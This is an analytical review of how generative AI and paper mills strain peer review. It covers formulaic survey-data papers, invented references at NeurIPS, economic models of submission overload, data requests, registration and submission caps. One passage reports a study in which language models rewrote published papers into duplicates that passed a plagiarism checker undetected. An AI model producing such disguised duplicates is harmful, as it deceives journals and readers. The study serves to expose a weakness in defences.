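AI-written reviews had no detectable effect on whether the journal rejected a paper. Gartenberg and colleagues think editors probably ignored these reviews and relied on their own judgment or on the other reviewers. Thiel takes the same result as mild support for openly using an AI system trained to review papers. The support is weak because a review that an editor ignores also has no effect on the decision. If Gartenberg and colleagues are right, the journal is getting fewer useful reviews than its totals suggest.

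### How polished prose lost its value

Editors cannot study every manuscript closely, so they use shortcuts such as, in the past, good writing. Cao (2026) explains in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* that institutions treated work that showed effort as a sign of quality because it took years of learning to produce. Careless authors found it hard to write clear, technically precise prose, so such prose suggested that the research was good, though it did not prove it.

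Kusumegi and colleagues tested whether this still holds. They measured the complexity of each abstract from the length of its sentences and words, and checked whether a journal or conference had published the paper by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI assistance, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared for promotional language, and in the scores reviewers gave to 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine learning conference.

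This result compares papers, not an author's output before and after a date, so the objection about dating adoption does not affect it. But papers posted in early 2024 had only months to get published, and Kusumegi and colleagues could not rule out every other difference between the groups. More complex wording may also indicate that a model wrote more of the text. The reversal would then partly reflect heavy model use by authors with weak papers.

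Suppose 40 of 100 submissions to a journal are strong, and 32 of the strong papers and 12 of the 60 weak ones are well written. An editor who sends only the well-written papers to reviewers sends 44, of which 73 per cent are strong. If every author now polishes the text with a language model, an editor following the same rule sends all 100, of which only 40 per cent are strong. The research hasn't changed, but reviewers have more than twice as much work. To restore the old standard, the editor would have to read each paper's methods and argument closely, which screening by writing quality had made unnecessary.

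Editors cannot use the reversal as a new shortcut either. They could treat elaborate prose as a warning only if they knew which papers were AI-assisted, and they would then penalise honest authors who used a model to correct their English. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will instead rely on an author's reputation or university, which would take away much of what language models offer newcomers.

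The two studies also disagree about what good writing is. Kusumegi and colleagues measure complexity by reversing the sign of the Flesch Reading Ease score. Gartenberg and colleagues use the same score to measure quality, so they count long words and sentences as bad writing. Thiel objects that the score reflects English-speaking readers' taste for short sentences and common words, and cannot measure the depth of an argument. That is a fair criticism of the claim that submissions are becoming less well written. But it does not explain why editors rejected papers with high AI scores more often, because they did so even after Gartenberg and colleagues allowed for readability.

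### Real data, worthless findings

An editor who checks the data instead of relying on the prose can still accept a worthless paper. The clearest examples come from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, or NHANES, which interviews, examines and tests about 10,000 Americans in each two-year round and posts the results for anyone to download. *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* points out that data from such a respected source give a paper instant credibility, even when its authors have only searched for variables that happen to be related.

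A recent round of the survey had more than 700 variables, which makes about 245,000 possible pairs. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, about 12,000 pairs would look statistically significant even if no variable had any real connection with another. An author can present one of these pairs as a link between a blood test and a disease and still report every number correctly.

*Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) identified 341 NHANES papers that each linked a single factor to a health condition. Journals published about four of these a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024. *More science friction for less science fiction* (Byrne and Stender, 2025) mentions reports that similar manuscripts were overwhelming some journals.

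Depression was the most popular condition, with 28 papers. Each reported a significant result as if its authors had tested only one idea. Suchak and colleagues applied a standard correction for testing 28 ideas on the same data, and only 13 of the results remained significant. Researchers can reasonably disagree about how many tests to correct for, and the true number may be much higher than 28, since authors who found nothing probably didn't publish.

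Some authors also used only part of the available data. Two papers linked the same measure of inflammation to diabetes, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although the survey had diabetes data from 1999 to 2020. There may have been good reasons for these choices, but selecting years gives an author more chances to find a significant result.

Language models cannot explain the whole surge, because the jump to 33 papers came in 2022 and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that year. Free software for downloading and analysing the survey already existed, so authors could follow a template before they had a model to write the text. Suchak and colleagues did not establish which papers came from mills or used AI.

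The evidence of duplication is more direct. Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, searched for NHANES papers that tested the same factor against the same condition in essentially the same population. They found 411 such papers, covering 156 combinations of factor and condition. In one year, six papers linked the same diet and lifestyle score to chronic kidney disease. The number of duplicates rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. In 67 cases, a journal published a duplicate of a paper it had already published.

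Maupin and colleagues then tested whether a language model could produce such duplicates without alerting a plagiarism checker. They had models rewrite three published papers and changed the numbers to suit a slightly different group of participants. Each rewrite took about two hours. A leading plagiarism checker found no more than 5 per cent overlap with any single source, too little to raise a warning. The test was small, and they never submitted the papers to a journal, but it shows that text matching offers little protection against this kind of copying.

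Several weak papers can together draw more citations than a better one. One careful analysis of the survey found that the link between low vitamin D and depression disappeared once the researchers accounted for diet quality and access to food. Maupin and colleagues found three simpler papers that reported the link as real, and those three had 30 citations between them, compared with two for the careful study. Other open data sources have attracted similar papers. The *Journal of Global Health’s Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* describe formulaic genetic studies based on UK Biobank, a large British health database, and papers that largely republish estimates from the Global Burden of Disease project.

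### Invented references at a leading AI conference

The fake references spreading in biomedical papers have also reached NeurIPS, one of the most prestigious AI conferences. Three to five experts reviewed each of the 5,290 papers it accepted in 2025. The detection company GPTZero scanned 4,841 of these papers and found 100 references, in 53 papers, that its staff confirmed by hand were invented.

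*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) sorted the 100 fabricated citations by type. In 66, the authors, title and publication details were all false. Another 27 mixed real and false details, such as a real paper's authors with the wrong title. Four gave a working link to an unrelated paper, so a reviewer who clicked it might have been satisfied. Two had obvious gaps, including one that gave the author's name as "Firstname Lastname". The last had a plausible title that matched no real work.

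The reviewers probably missed the invented references because they did not check them. Lack of expertise is an unlikely explanation, since they knew as much about language models as anyone. Checking 50 references at two minutes each would take an hour and forty minutes, on top of reading the paper. Most of the affected papers contained only one or two invented references, so a spot check of five or ten would usually have missed them.

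GPTZero found no invented references in about 99 per cent of the papers it scanned. The other papers' authors may not have known about the errors. Ansari traced one false reference to an early version of another paper, from which a model may have learned it. But the authors had put their names to reference lists they had evidently not checked, and reviewers had trusted them to check.

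## Why can more submissions make each check worse?

A paper takes as long to check in a busy year as in a quiet one. If a journal's reviewers can spare 1,000 hours a year, they can give 200 papers five hours each, but 400 papers only two and a half. Submissions usually grow more slowly than this doubling. Submissions to arXiv were 26.8 per cent higher in the first eight months of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*. If a journal's submissions grew that fast and its total reviewing time stayed the same, each paper would get 21 per cent less time.

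Halving the time spent on a review cuts its precision by less than half, because reviewers tend to notice the most obvious problems first. *Fighting Fire with Fire*, a *Management Science* article about running journals, gives an example where the precision of a review is 1 − e^(−t), where t is the time spent and 1 is the best the reviewer could ever do. If a reviewer has enough time to reach a precision of 0.70, halving that time lowers it to 0.45, and halving it again lowers it to 0.26. The proportional loss grows with each halving, from about 35 per cent to more than 40 per cent.

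A journal can keep spending the same time checking each paper if it makes authors wait. In the same article, the average wait is 1/(μ − λ), where μ is the number of papers the journal can handle in a month and λ is the number that arrive. For a journal that can handle 100 a month, the wait doubles when arrivals rise from 80 to 90, and becomes ten times longer when they rise from 90 to 99. If arrivals stay above 100, the backlog keeps growing.

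These calculations treat the number of submissions as given. But authors choose where to submit partly by guessing how reviewers will judge their work, so worse reviewing can bring in more papers.

### How worse reviewing attracts more papers

*Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2026) adapts a model that the economists Adda and Ottaviani built for grant competitions. In the model, each author has one finished manuscript and can either send it to an elite journal or publish it immediately in a very large journal that takes everything else. The elite journal has room for a fixed share, k, of all manuscripts.

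Each author has a rough private idea of how good their manuscript is. The letter q is the author's rank by that private estimate, from 0 for the least confident author to 1 for the most confident, and a(q) is the probability that the elite journal would accept that author's manuscript. Acceptance is worth v to the author. Submitting costs c, which includes both effort and the cost of delaying publication elsewhere. An author submits only if the expected reward covers the cost:

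v · a(q) ≥ c

Dividing both sides by v shows that an author needs at least a c/v chance of acceptance. The journal sends every submission to reviewers, whose scores reflect its quality with some random error, and accepts those that score above a cut-off. It sets the cut-off so that the accepted papers exactly fill its space. If q̂ is the least confident author who submits, this second condition is:

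∫ a(q) dq = k, taken from q̂ to 1

Bergstrom and Gross illustrate the model with k = 0.2, so the journal has room for a fifth of all manuscripts. When v/c is 5, authors submit only if they have at least a 20 per cent chance of acceptance. When v/c is 10, a 10 per cent chance is enough. An author with a 15 per cent chance would therefore submit only in the second case.

The ratio doubles if acceptance becomes twice as valuable or submitting becomes half as burdensome. Bergstrom and Gross emphasise the growing career rewards for publishing in top journals. Language models could also raise the ratio by reducing the work of preparing a submission, although they would not shorten the delay.

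Noisier reviewing also encourages submissions. When scores are accurate, a weak paper has almost no chance of getting in. As scores become more random, strong papers miss out more often and weak ones get in more often, so more authors find it worthwhile to submit.

Solving the two conditions numerically shows the size of these effects. The error in review scores is given as a standard deviation, in units where manuscript quality has a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation of authors' errors about their own work is 1 throughout. The last column shows the average quality of the published papers on a scale where 0 is the result of choosing at random and 100 is the result of publishing exactly the best fifth.

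| v/c | Error in review scores | Lowest chance worth taking | Authors who submit | Quality of published papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 20% | 55% | 76 |
| 10 | 1 | 10% | 74% | 73 |
| 5 | 2 | 20% | 66% | 56 |
| 10 | 2 | 10% | 90% | 48 |

Doubling v/c gives reviewers about a third more work but hardly changes what the journal publishes, as long as the reviews stay equally accurate. The serious harm to readers comes when the reviews become less accurate. Bergstrom and Gross point out that, in general, extra submissions can raise or lower the quality of published papers, because some come from authors who underestimate their own good work.

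The feedback loop appears when accuracy depends on workload. Editors prefer to invite their best reviewers. When submissions rise, they must ask those reviewers to do more or invite less suitable ones, and the scores become less accurate. More authors then decide that a weak paper is worth submitting, which adds to the workload again. In the table, a journal that starts in the first row and whose v/c doubles would move to the second row if nothing else changed. If the extra work also doubled the error in its reviews, it would move to the fourth.

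Rejected papers add to the load because their authors can send them to another journal. Bergstrom and Gross consider an extreme case in which authors know exactly how good their papers are and can try an unlimited number of equally good journals. Only the best fifth of manuscripts are submitted, and all of them are eventually published. Yet the weakest of them needs five attempts on average when v/c is 5, and ten when v/c is 10. Reviewing doesn't filter out any of these papers, and only keeps the odds of acceptance low enough to deter everyone else from submitting.

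### Does the loop end in collapse?

A feedback loop can level off. Suppose 100 extra papers make reviewing bad enough to attract 50 more, which attract another 25, and so on. The total increase approaches 200 papers. If each batch instead attracted another at least as large, the total would grow without limit.

In a footnote to their preprint, Bergstrom and Gross (2025) say the loop could in principle continue until every author submits every manuscript, but they think this is unlikely under reasonable settings and note that peer review has not yet fully unravelled. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, describes the result more dramatically, citing the model as showing that noisier review can push the system into collapse.

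Even without a collapse, the loop can make a temporary surge last longer. Reviews stay worse than usual for a while after the surge ends, which keeps submissions high, and the extra submissions slow the reviews' recovery. Bergstrom and Gross suggest this may be one reason why changes in reviewers' behaviour after the COVID-19 pandemic have persisted.

The crucial assumption is that accuracy falls as workload rises. This is plausible, and editors do have to send more invitations than they used to, but Bergstrom and Gross base their argument on how editors choose reviewers and do not measure the effect. The evidence that reviewing was already noisy is stronger. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) cites experiments at NeurIPS that found substantial inconsistency in reviewers' judgments before the recent surge. In the paper's own model, a moderate further increase in noise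 lowers the quality of accepted work by 14 per cent.

Bergstrom and Gross also assume that the manuscripts already exist and that their quality is fixed, but authors choose what kind of work to do. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) models authors choosing between exploratory research and work designed mainly to get accepted, and reviewers choosing between checking carefully and relying on superficial signs of quality. When work designed for acceptance becomes easier to produce, authors start switching to it while most reviews are still careful. A journal that waits for its reviews to deteriorate before acting could therefore be too late to prevent the switch. The model's numbers are illustrative, so an editor can't use them to estimate how much time remains.

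### When effort stops revealing quality

Before language models, good prose was what economists call a costly signal. It was some evidence of quality because weaker candidates did not think imitating it was worth the effort. Achim examines what happens to peer review when imitating it takes little effort.

In Achim's model, researchers know how promising their projects are, but the editor sees only each paper's scope, meaning how ambitious and extensive it is. The editor announces in advance how deeply reviewers will examine papers of each scope. Researchers want a deep review because it can turn their claims into established knowledge. The editor tries to use the available reviewing time to produce as much verified knowledge as possible, defined as the expected scientific contribution that review establishes.

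An example with invented numbers shows how scope can separate strong researchers from weak ones. Suppose the editor offers a thorough review for an ambitious paper and a light one for a modest paper. To a weak researcher, the ambitious paper is worth 10 points and the modest one 6. The ambitious paper takes 5 points' worth of extra work, which is more than the 4 points it would gain, so the weak researcher writes the modest one. A strong researcher's claims are more likely to survive a thorough review, so the ambitious paper gains them 8 points, which is more than the extra work takes. The editor can therefore direct most of the reviewing time to strong research by looking at scope.

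Now suppose better tools reduce the effort of the extra work from 5 points to 1. The weak researcher can gain 4 points for 1 point of effort, so both submit ambitious papers. The editor could demand more than four times as much extra material, which would again make imitation take more effort than it is worth, but reviewers would have to check all of it. Or the editor could make the two reviews more alike until imitation gains less than 1 point. Reviewers would then give strong research less scrutiny than it deserves and weak research more.

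Achim proves that neither response works indefinitely. As production costs approach zero, keeping a fixed gap between the rewards for ambitious and modest papers eventually takes more reviewing time than any finite budget can provide. Past a certain level of technology, further advances no longer increase the knowledge that a fixed amount of reviewing time can verify, and may reduce it, even if the editor always uses the best possible rule.

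The result holds even if editors make no mistakes. Past the threshold, any rule that keeps weak researchers from imitating strong ones would have worked at least as well slightly earlier, when imitation took more effort. An editor then could have used the same rule with the same amount of checking, so later progress in writing tools cannot help.

Reviewers can make the loss worse by volunteering less time, which Achim assumes they do when an average hour of reviewing contributes less to science. Suppose 1 per cent more reviewing time would verify 0.5 per cent more knowledge, and the burden of each extra hour on reviewers rises steadily. By Achim's formula, the loss is then a third larger than it would have been if their time were fixed.

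The decline can level off if the editor stops trying to separate strong papers from weak ones, since there is then no distinction left to lose. It continues if treating them differently still saves reviewers' time, because the editor then keeps trying to tell them apart.

### The harm disappears when quality is visible

Achim also solves the model for an editor who can see each project's quality, so weak researchers gain nothing by imitating strong ones. The number of researchers, the reviewers and the technology are the same. In this version, making research easier to produce never reduces verified knowledge or reviewing time, and may increase both.

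So in this model the harm comes from editors' inability to readily see a paper's quality, not from the volume of papers, because each researcher submits only one paper however easy writing becomes. In practice, many would submit more, and reviewers would have less time for each paper, which would add to the loss that Achim describes. If an editor could recognise good work at a glance, easier writing would be much less of a problem, because reviewers could spend their time on the papers that deserved it.

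The theorem shows that a threshold exists but not where it is, so we cannot use it to determine whether peer review has passed that point. Social benefit also depends on more than verified knowledge. Making research easier to produce saves labour, and Achim notes that the overall effect on welfare could be positive or negative.

Some of the assumptions have support. Kusumegi and colleagues found that complex prose no longer predicts publication in the usual way, which suggests that at least one signal that used to take effort has weakened, although complex prose is not the same as ambitious research. Achim also cites Galdin and Silbert, who found that generative AI made tailored job applications less informative and employers less able to identify stronger workers. Tite and Schroter surveyed reviewers and found that a paper's expected contribution to its field was among their main reasons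 for agreeing to review it.

A weaker assumption is that technology makes research easier to do but not easier to review. Some reviewers already use language models, so reviews may be taking less time. But reviews done with their help may also be worse, given the *Organization Science* evidence that they discuss data less.

### What would fees do?

In the Bergstrom and Gross model, a fee raises c, the cost of submission. If acceptance has become twice as valuable, raising v/c from 5 to 10, doubling c restores the 20 per cent threshold. Fewer hopeful authors submit, and the loop runs in reverse. But Bergstrom and Gross are wary of fees, because an author's willingness to pay depends on how much money they have as well as how confident they are. They also conjecture that when journals compete, one that is costly to submit to may drive away its best authors, who have little to gain from facing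 fewer rivals.

Achim distinguishes flat fees from fees that rise with a paper's scope. A flat fee can discourage people from submitting at all, but it doesn't separate strong papers from weak ones, because the fee is the same for both. A fee that rises with scope can take the place of the effort that technology has saved. In the earlier example, a surcharge of between 3 and 7 points on ambitious papers would deter the weak researcher, who gains 4 and loses 1 to the extra work, but not the strong one, who gains 8. In Achim's own two-researcher example, such a fee can achieve the same result as if the editor could see quality, provided papers are easy enough to produce.

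A submission fee at one journal may only shift submissions to other journals. *The Price of Submission* (Fourie, 2026) models authors who submit to a lower-ranked journal after each rejection. In this model, a fee reduces total refereeing only if authors give up, try fewer journals or move to journals that require fewer referee reports.

A limit on submissions per author, by contrast, makes authors choose their best manuscripts. Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, compares such limits with a fee that produces the same expected amount of reviewing. When authors have plenty of manuscripts, the fee can exclude some authors entirely. A limit lets everyone submit, but it holds back an author who has several excellent papers at once.

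### Better first screening

Bergstrom and Gross find that desk rejection can help authors, readers and reviewers at the same time, at least for a single journal with the settings they tried. The editor needs only a rough idea of a paper's quality, though the benefit shrinks as that idea gets rougher. Journals that share reviewers have less reason to desk-reject papers. Each journal gets the full benefit of a review it requests, but tiring out the reviewer harms all of them, so they send out more papers for review than would be best for the group.

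In Achim's model, better information before review is valuable because it reduces the need to rely on scope. Past the threshold, its value grows as writing becomes easier. This holds only if authors cannot manipulate the information, as they could if a screening program rewarded polished English.

A first screen can be fairly inaccurate and still be useful if enough people take part. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) models a system in which twenty researchers each rank a short summary of a paper against other summaries. Even if each ranking is twice as noisy as a full review, the system accepts about 90.5 per cent of papers that fall between the top 3 and top 10 per cent. At three times the noise, it still accepts 85.8 per cent. Nobody has measured how much accuracy reviewers lose by reading only summaries, and extra readers cannot correct a mistake they all share.

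### How much cheaper must checking become?

Anything that adds good reviewing time weakens the loop Bergstrom and Gross describe. They suggest paying reviewers, which would let journals recruit more help when submissions rise but might discourage people who now review out of a sense of duty. Achim finds that reducing the time needed for a given depth of review never lowers the amount of verified knowledge and can usually be used to raise it. Software that checks calculations or code could save reviewers time, freeing experts to judge whether a finding is new and important.

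Kuhle's model gives a more exact condition. Readers have a fixed amount of attention and can ignore a paper, check it or trust it without checking. Their choice depends on the author's reputation, the probability that the author's papers are correct. Suppose using a correct result gains a reader 1 and using a wrong one loses 2. If the attention needed for a check is worth 0.2, readers check authors whose papers are right between 20 and 90 per cent of the time. They ignore anyone below that range and trust anyone above it. As papers multiply, attention becomes scarcer, so the attention each check takes becomes more valuable. When it is worth 0.5, the range narrows to between 50 and 75 per cent. When it is worth two-thirds, readers check nobody and trust authors who are right more than two-thirds of the time.

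An experiment by Huber and colleagues, which Kuhle cites, suggests that reviewers rely on reputation. Rejection was recommended by 23 per cent of reviewers when the paper named only its Nobel laureate co-author, 48 per cent when it was anonymous and 65 per cent when it named only a junior co-author.

Kuhle shows that when readers' attention is fixed, they check work from a wider range of authors only if the effort of checking a paper falls by a larger proportion than the effort of writing one. If writing a paper takes a tenth of the effort it did before and checking one takes a fifth, readers can check five times as many papers, but a smaller share of those written.

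## Which defences against paper mills have worked?

Reviewers can check more papers if each check takes less effort, but a journal can also ask authors for material that lets reviewers learn more from the same effort. The best-tested defence of this kind is to ask for the records behind a study before publishing it. Publishers, conferences and governments have adopted many other defences, but for most of them there is no evidence on whether they work.

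### Asking for the underlying data

In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (2020), Carlisle, an editor at *Anaesthesia*, examined 526 randomised trials that the journal received between February 2017 and March 2020. For 153 of them, the journal had individual patient data, meaning a spreadsheet of every measurement for every participant. Carlisle found false data in 67 of these trials (44 per cent) and in 6 of the other 373 (2 per cent). Carlisle called the worst trials "zombies", because the journal would have had to retract them if it had published them. There were 40 zombies among the trials with individual patient data and 3 among those without.

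The 44 per cent is not an estimate of how many trials in general contain false data, because the journal did not choose the 153 trials at random. Until early 2019 it asked for data only when something looked wrong, such as copied text or false data in the authors' earlier work. It then began asking for data with every trial from the seven countries that submitted the most manuscripts: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Turkey.

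Comparing all submissions before and after the change avoids part of this problem:

| | Before March 2019 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trials submitted | 314 | 212 |
| Trials with patient data | 5% | 65% |
| False data found | 4% | 29% |
| "Zombie" trials found | 3% | 17% |
| False data found in trials from China | 4 of 47 | 23 of 49 |

The last row is the most persuasive because it compares trials from the same country. The difference is much more likely to have arisen because Carlisle could now see what earlier authors had kept to themselves than because Chinese anaesthetists began submitting false data five times as often within about a year.

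"False data", though, includes impossible values and wrong calculations, which can be honest mistakes. After the change, the journal also obtained data for 29 trials from outside the seven countries, probably in most cases because it had provisionally accepted them. By Carlisle's figures, 12 of those 29 contained false data, close to the share among the seven countries, but only one was a zombie, compared with 34 of the 108 from the seven countries. Those 29 trials had already impressed the editors, which may explain some of the gap. Carlisle also knew where each trial came from, made the judgments alone, and concedes that earlier findings may have magnified a personal bias against some countries.

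Patient data help because they give a journal much more to check. A typical trial paper gives ten numbers, the average and spread of five characteristics such as age and weight, while the median spreadsheet had 4,559 cells. Somebody who invents patients by copying blocks of rows can still report normal averages, but the copies remain in the spreadsheet. Carlisle found copied rows in one trial that the journal had already published by sorting its 536 rows by age, height and weight. About 84 per cent of the trials with false data had passed a statistical test of their summary figures, so a journal that requests data only when the summary looks odd will miss most of them.

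This kind of checking is slow. Carlisle spent more than 24 hours on that one spreadsheet, and sometimes found false data only on a second or third look. In another trial, Carlisle noticed repeated sequences of numbers only at the paper's fourth revision. The authors then explained that an uncredited medical student had made up the data.

Getting the data takes much less effort. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) describes nine months in which *Anaesthesia* emailed authors to request patient data for every trial it sent for review, with one reminder. Of 68 groups of authors, 59 supplied it. Six groups found errors in their own manuscripts after the request, before the journal had pointed out a problem, and one group withdrew its paper without sending data. Requiring data may exclude a few honest authors, since one group refused on ethical grounds. But Bramley did not have the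 resources to check whether the data reproduced the published results, and fabricators have little to fear if nobody checks the data they send.

Rejecting a paper also keeps it out of only one journal, and readers may still find it in another. Other journals later published 21 of the trials in which Carlisle had found false data, including 14 zombies. Carlisle did not try to establish whether any came from a paper mill.

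Some people who compile medical evidence now screen trials themselves. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* describes how Alfirevic and colleagues applied a trustworthiness checklist to 374 trials in 18 Cochrane reviews and judged that 95 of them, a quarter, should be excluded. Excluding them changed the results of 14 reviews and made an important difference to the conclusions of six. A guideline on polycystic ovary syndrome excluded 45 per cent of eligible trials on similar grounds. Screening can therefore alter medical advice, but these figures don't show how many of the excluded trials were honest.

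### What registration can and cannot catch

Researchers who register a trial describe it in a public database, ideally before they start, and state which outcomes they will measure. Registration makes it harder to measure ten outcomes and report only the one that showed an effect, but it does much less to stop someone from inventing the patients.

Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, re-examined 209 trials from the last year of Carlisle's sample. They classed 35 as problematic, meaning bad enough to warrant retraction. Registration was about as common among the problematic trials (94 per cent) as among the rest (93 per cent), so it could not separate the two groups alone. The main outcome matched the registered one in 69 per cent of problematic trials and 82 per cent of the others, but with so few problematic trials the difference could be due to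 chance.

A standard assessment of study design didn't help either, since an invented trial can have an excellent design. Bramley and colleagues rated 34 per cent of the problematic trials as being at high risk of bias, compared with 44 per cent of trials with milder integrity problems. All 35 problematic trials had patient data available, though this partly reflects which trials the journal had been able to examine closely.

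Registration might catch more if journals compared the registered plan with the paper line by line, but most plans contain too little detail. Only 11 of the 209 trials had a registered analysis plan that the researchers could match to the paper. Some journals may not check the registration number. In October 2026, Retraction Watch reported that a journal was investigating a heart-device paper that carried the registration number of a different trial.

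Registration would also do little to stop the formulaic papers based on public health surveys, because authors can download the data, find a significant result and then register a plan to look for it.

### Checking names and sharing records

Many of the frauds at Hindawi and elsewhere depended on invented people, such as reviewers with false email addresses and a guest editor whom nobody could trace. Identity checks should make such people harder to invent. *Authorship-for-Sale* (Dominy, 2026) describes two efforts to verify identities. JMIR Publications is developing a verification service called opensci.id, and United2Act, a collaboration of publishers and institutions, wants a shared way to authenticate authors, reviewers and editors. Neither has a measured effect on fraud yet.

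Identity checks are a weaker defence against the sale of authorship. The customer is usually a real doctor or lecturer who wants the paper under their own name, and can pass the check honestly. Checks would stop a mill from impersonating its customers when writing to the journal, but a customer could still forward the mill's replies. Strict checks could also exclude honest researchers who don't have a university email address.

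Sharing submission records across publishers lets journals warn each other about suspect manuscripts. Carlisle complained that anaesthesia journals had no official forum for doing this, and that confidentiality rules and perhaps rivalry got in the way. The 14 zombie trials that appeared elsewhere suggest that, without such warnings, a trial one journal suspects can still be published by another. Comparing records can also reveal frauds that no single submission would show. Carlisle noticed that three trials from the same authors had some of the same patients, with altered ages, heights or weights, only when reading the three spreadsheets together.

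The STM Integrity Hub has 49 member organisations, which is evidence that shared screening is widely adopted, but not that fewer fabricated papers get published. To measure its effect, members could count how many manuscripts they stopped because of another publisher's information, and how many of those later turned out to be sound. The second number matters because sharing also spreads mistakes. If one journal wrongly suspects an author, the author can normally try another, but a shared warning could reach dozens of publishers.

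### Turning away formulaic papers

Publishers can save reviewers' time by rejecting formulaic papers before review. Richardson and Spick (2025), in *Meeting the challenges posed by mass-produced manuscripts and click-data science*, advise editors on how to recognise them. They name the US drug regulator's database of reported side effects as a common source of data for these papers, along with NHANES and UK Biobank. The papers often use real data and suitable statistics, so asking for the data or checking the calculations would not expose them.

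An editor has to ask instead why the authors chose this factor, this disease and these years. That takes only a few minutes and doesn't require proof of dishonesty. But it relies on judgment, and an editor in a hurry could start rejecting anything based on a familiar dataset. That would hurt researchers who use free data because they cannot afford to collect their own. Richardson and Spick recommend this check but do not report a trial of it, so it is unknown how many worthless papers it stops or how many good ones it rejects.

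### Do limits on submissions reduce the load?

In October 2025 arXiv stopped considering survey articles and position papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had already reviewed and accepted them (*Attention Authors*, 2025). 404 Media quotes arXiv's complaint that many of the surveys it received were "little more than annotated bibliographies". The rule probably saves arXiv's moderators some work, although the announcement gives no count of the papers affected. The rule also shifts that work to journals and conferences, where reviewers are already scarce.

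Some of the papers may go elsewhere. The Stanford Digital Repository responded by inviting Stanford authors to post their surveys and position papers there and receive a permanent identifier immediately. Authors without access to such a repository have fewer alternatives.

A year later arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month, starting on 1 October 2026. Boboris (2026) announced the policy in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, after a month in which submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the mathematics forum Mathstodon, points out that rejected submissions count towards the limit but papers that a co-author submits do not. The blogger telescoper (2026) predicted that large collaborations would get around the limit by taking turns to submit.

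The first month's count is discouraging because arXiv submissions rose from 40,363 in September to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October has an extra day, so the daily average rose by only about 1 per cent. Submissions had doubled in two years, growing by about 3 per cent a month, so the limit may have slowed growth slightly. One month is too short to tell, especially as submissions vary with the academic calendar.

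A limit per person was never likely to produce one. In Contaldi's figures, about two-thirds of the growth in mathematics submissions comes from a larger number of authors, most of whom would never reach the limit. Boboris describes the policy as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation, and it may still be useful as that.

Conferences face even faster growth. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, reports that the machine learning conference ICLR received 12,000 submissions for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. STOC itself received about 800 in each of the last two years and expects 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new limits. It has adopted a submission cap for 2027. The computer vision conference CVPR has also adopted limits, set out in its *2027 Author Guidelines*, as have the main language processing conferences, through their shared system,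 in ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026).

| Venue | Limit per author | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| STOC | 5 papers | Named authors, public manuscripts and a video explaining each paper |
| CVPR | 25 papers | Only one paper if none of its authors qualifies as a reviewer |
| ACL Rolling Review | 20 papers, 5 as first author | A qualified reviewer for each paper, or entry in a lottery |

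The other conditions probably matter more than the caps. About 38 per cent of the roughly 17,000 papers that ACL Rolling Review received in May 2026 came from authors with no available publication record. Its organisers considered letting newcomers submit one paper without supplying a reviewer, but decided against it because most authors who supplied no reviewer had submitted only one paper. A cap of 20 papers, or even two, would not have reduced these single submissions.

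ACL Rolling Review therefore ties the number of papers it reviews to the number of reviewers. Each paper must name a qualified person willing to review other papers, and each person can support at most two papers. Papers without a reviewer to name enter a lottery for any spare capacity. The rule will limit the load if the organisers enforce it, but it doesn't select for quality, so an excellent paper by an unknown student can lose the lottery. To make this less likely, the organisers have widened the qualifications for reviewers and plan to match newcomers with mentors. Authors can also nominate an outsider who vouches for the work. Mills that already sell author places could try to sell these endorsements too, which may be one reason the organisers say they will penalise people who repeatedly endorse poor work.

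STOC's video tests whether at least one author understands the paper. An honest author can record one easily, but the journalists and chemists who bought places on a paper about entrepreneurship in Omsk might have struggled. However, only one author has to appear, reviewers do not have to watch, and a person can understand a result that is false. Naming the authors may also lead reviewers to favour famous ones, as they did in the experiment with a Nobel laureate. STOC's organisers call all these policies experiments.

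Journals outside computer science have begun to cap submissions too. The American Journal of Political Science's *New AJPS Submission Cap Policy* (2026) links its cap to the many parts of writing a paper that AI has made easier. Funders have also set limits. In 2025 the US National Institutes of Health introduced a maximum of six applications a year for each lead researcher. Such limits restrain prolific individuals, but they hardly affect a paper mill, because it sells each paper to a different group of customers, and a customer who needs one publication for a promotion will never reach the cap.

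A submission fee would at least apply to every paper. Some economics and finance journals have charged them for decades. This shows that fees are workable, but not that they deter fraud. A fee high enough to deter a mill that collects $3,000 a paper could also exclude honest authors in poorer countries.

### Punishing the buyers

China has gone further than most countries in punishing people who buy papers. On 5 November 2026 its National Health Commission published twelve paper-mill cases, its sixth batch, which the news site ScienceNet reproduced. One hospital doctor had paid a mill to submit a paper containing fabricated data, which a journal published in 2021. The doctor cannot lead or join publicly funded research projects for ten years or apply for promotion for five. Another doctor, who bought a paper that appeared in 2017, must also repay prize money and cannot be promoted for six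 years. A third had bought experimental data for a paper that no journal published, and received a five-year ban.

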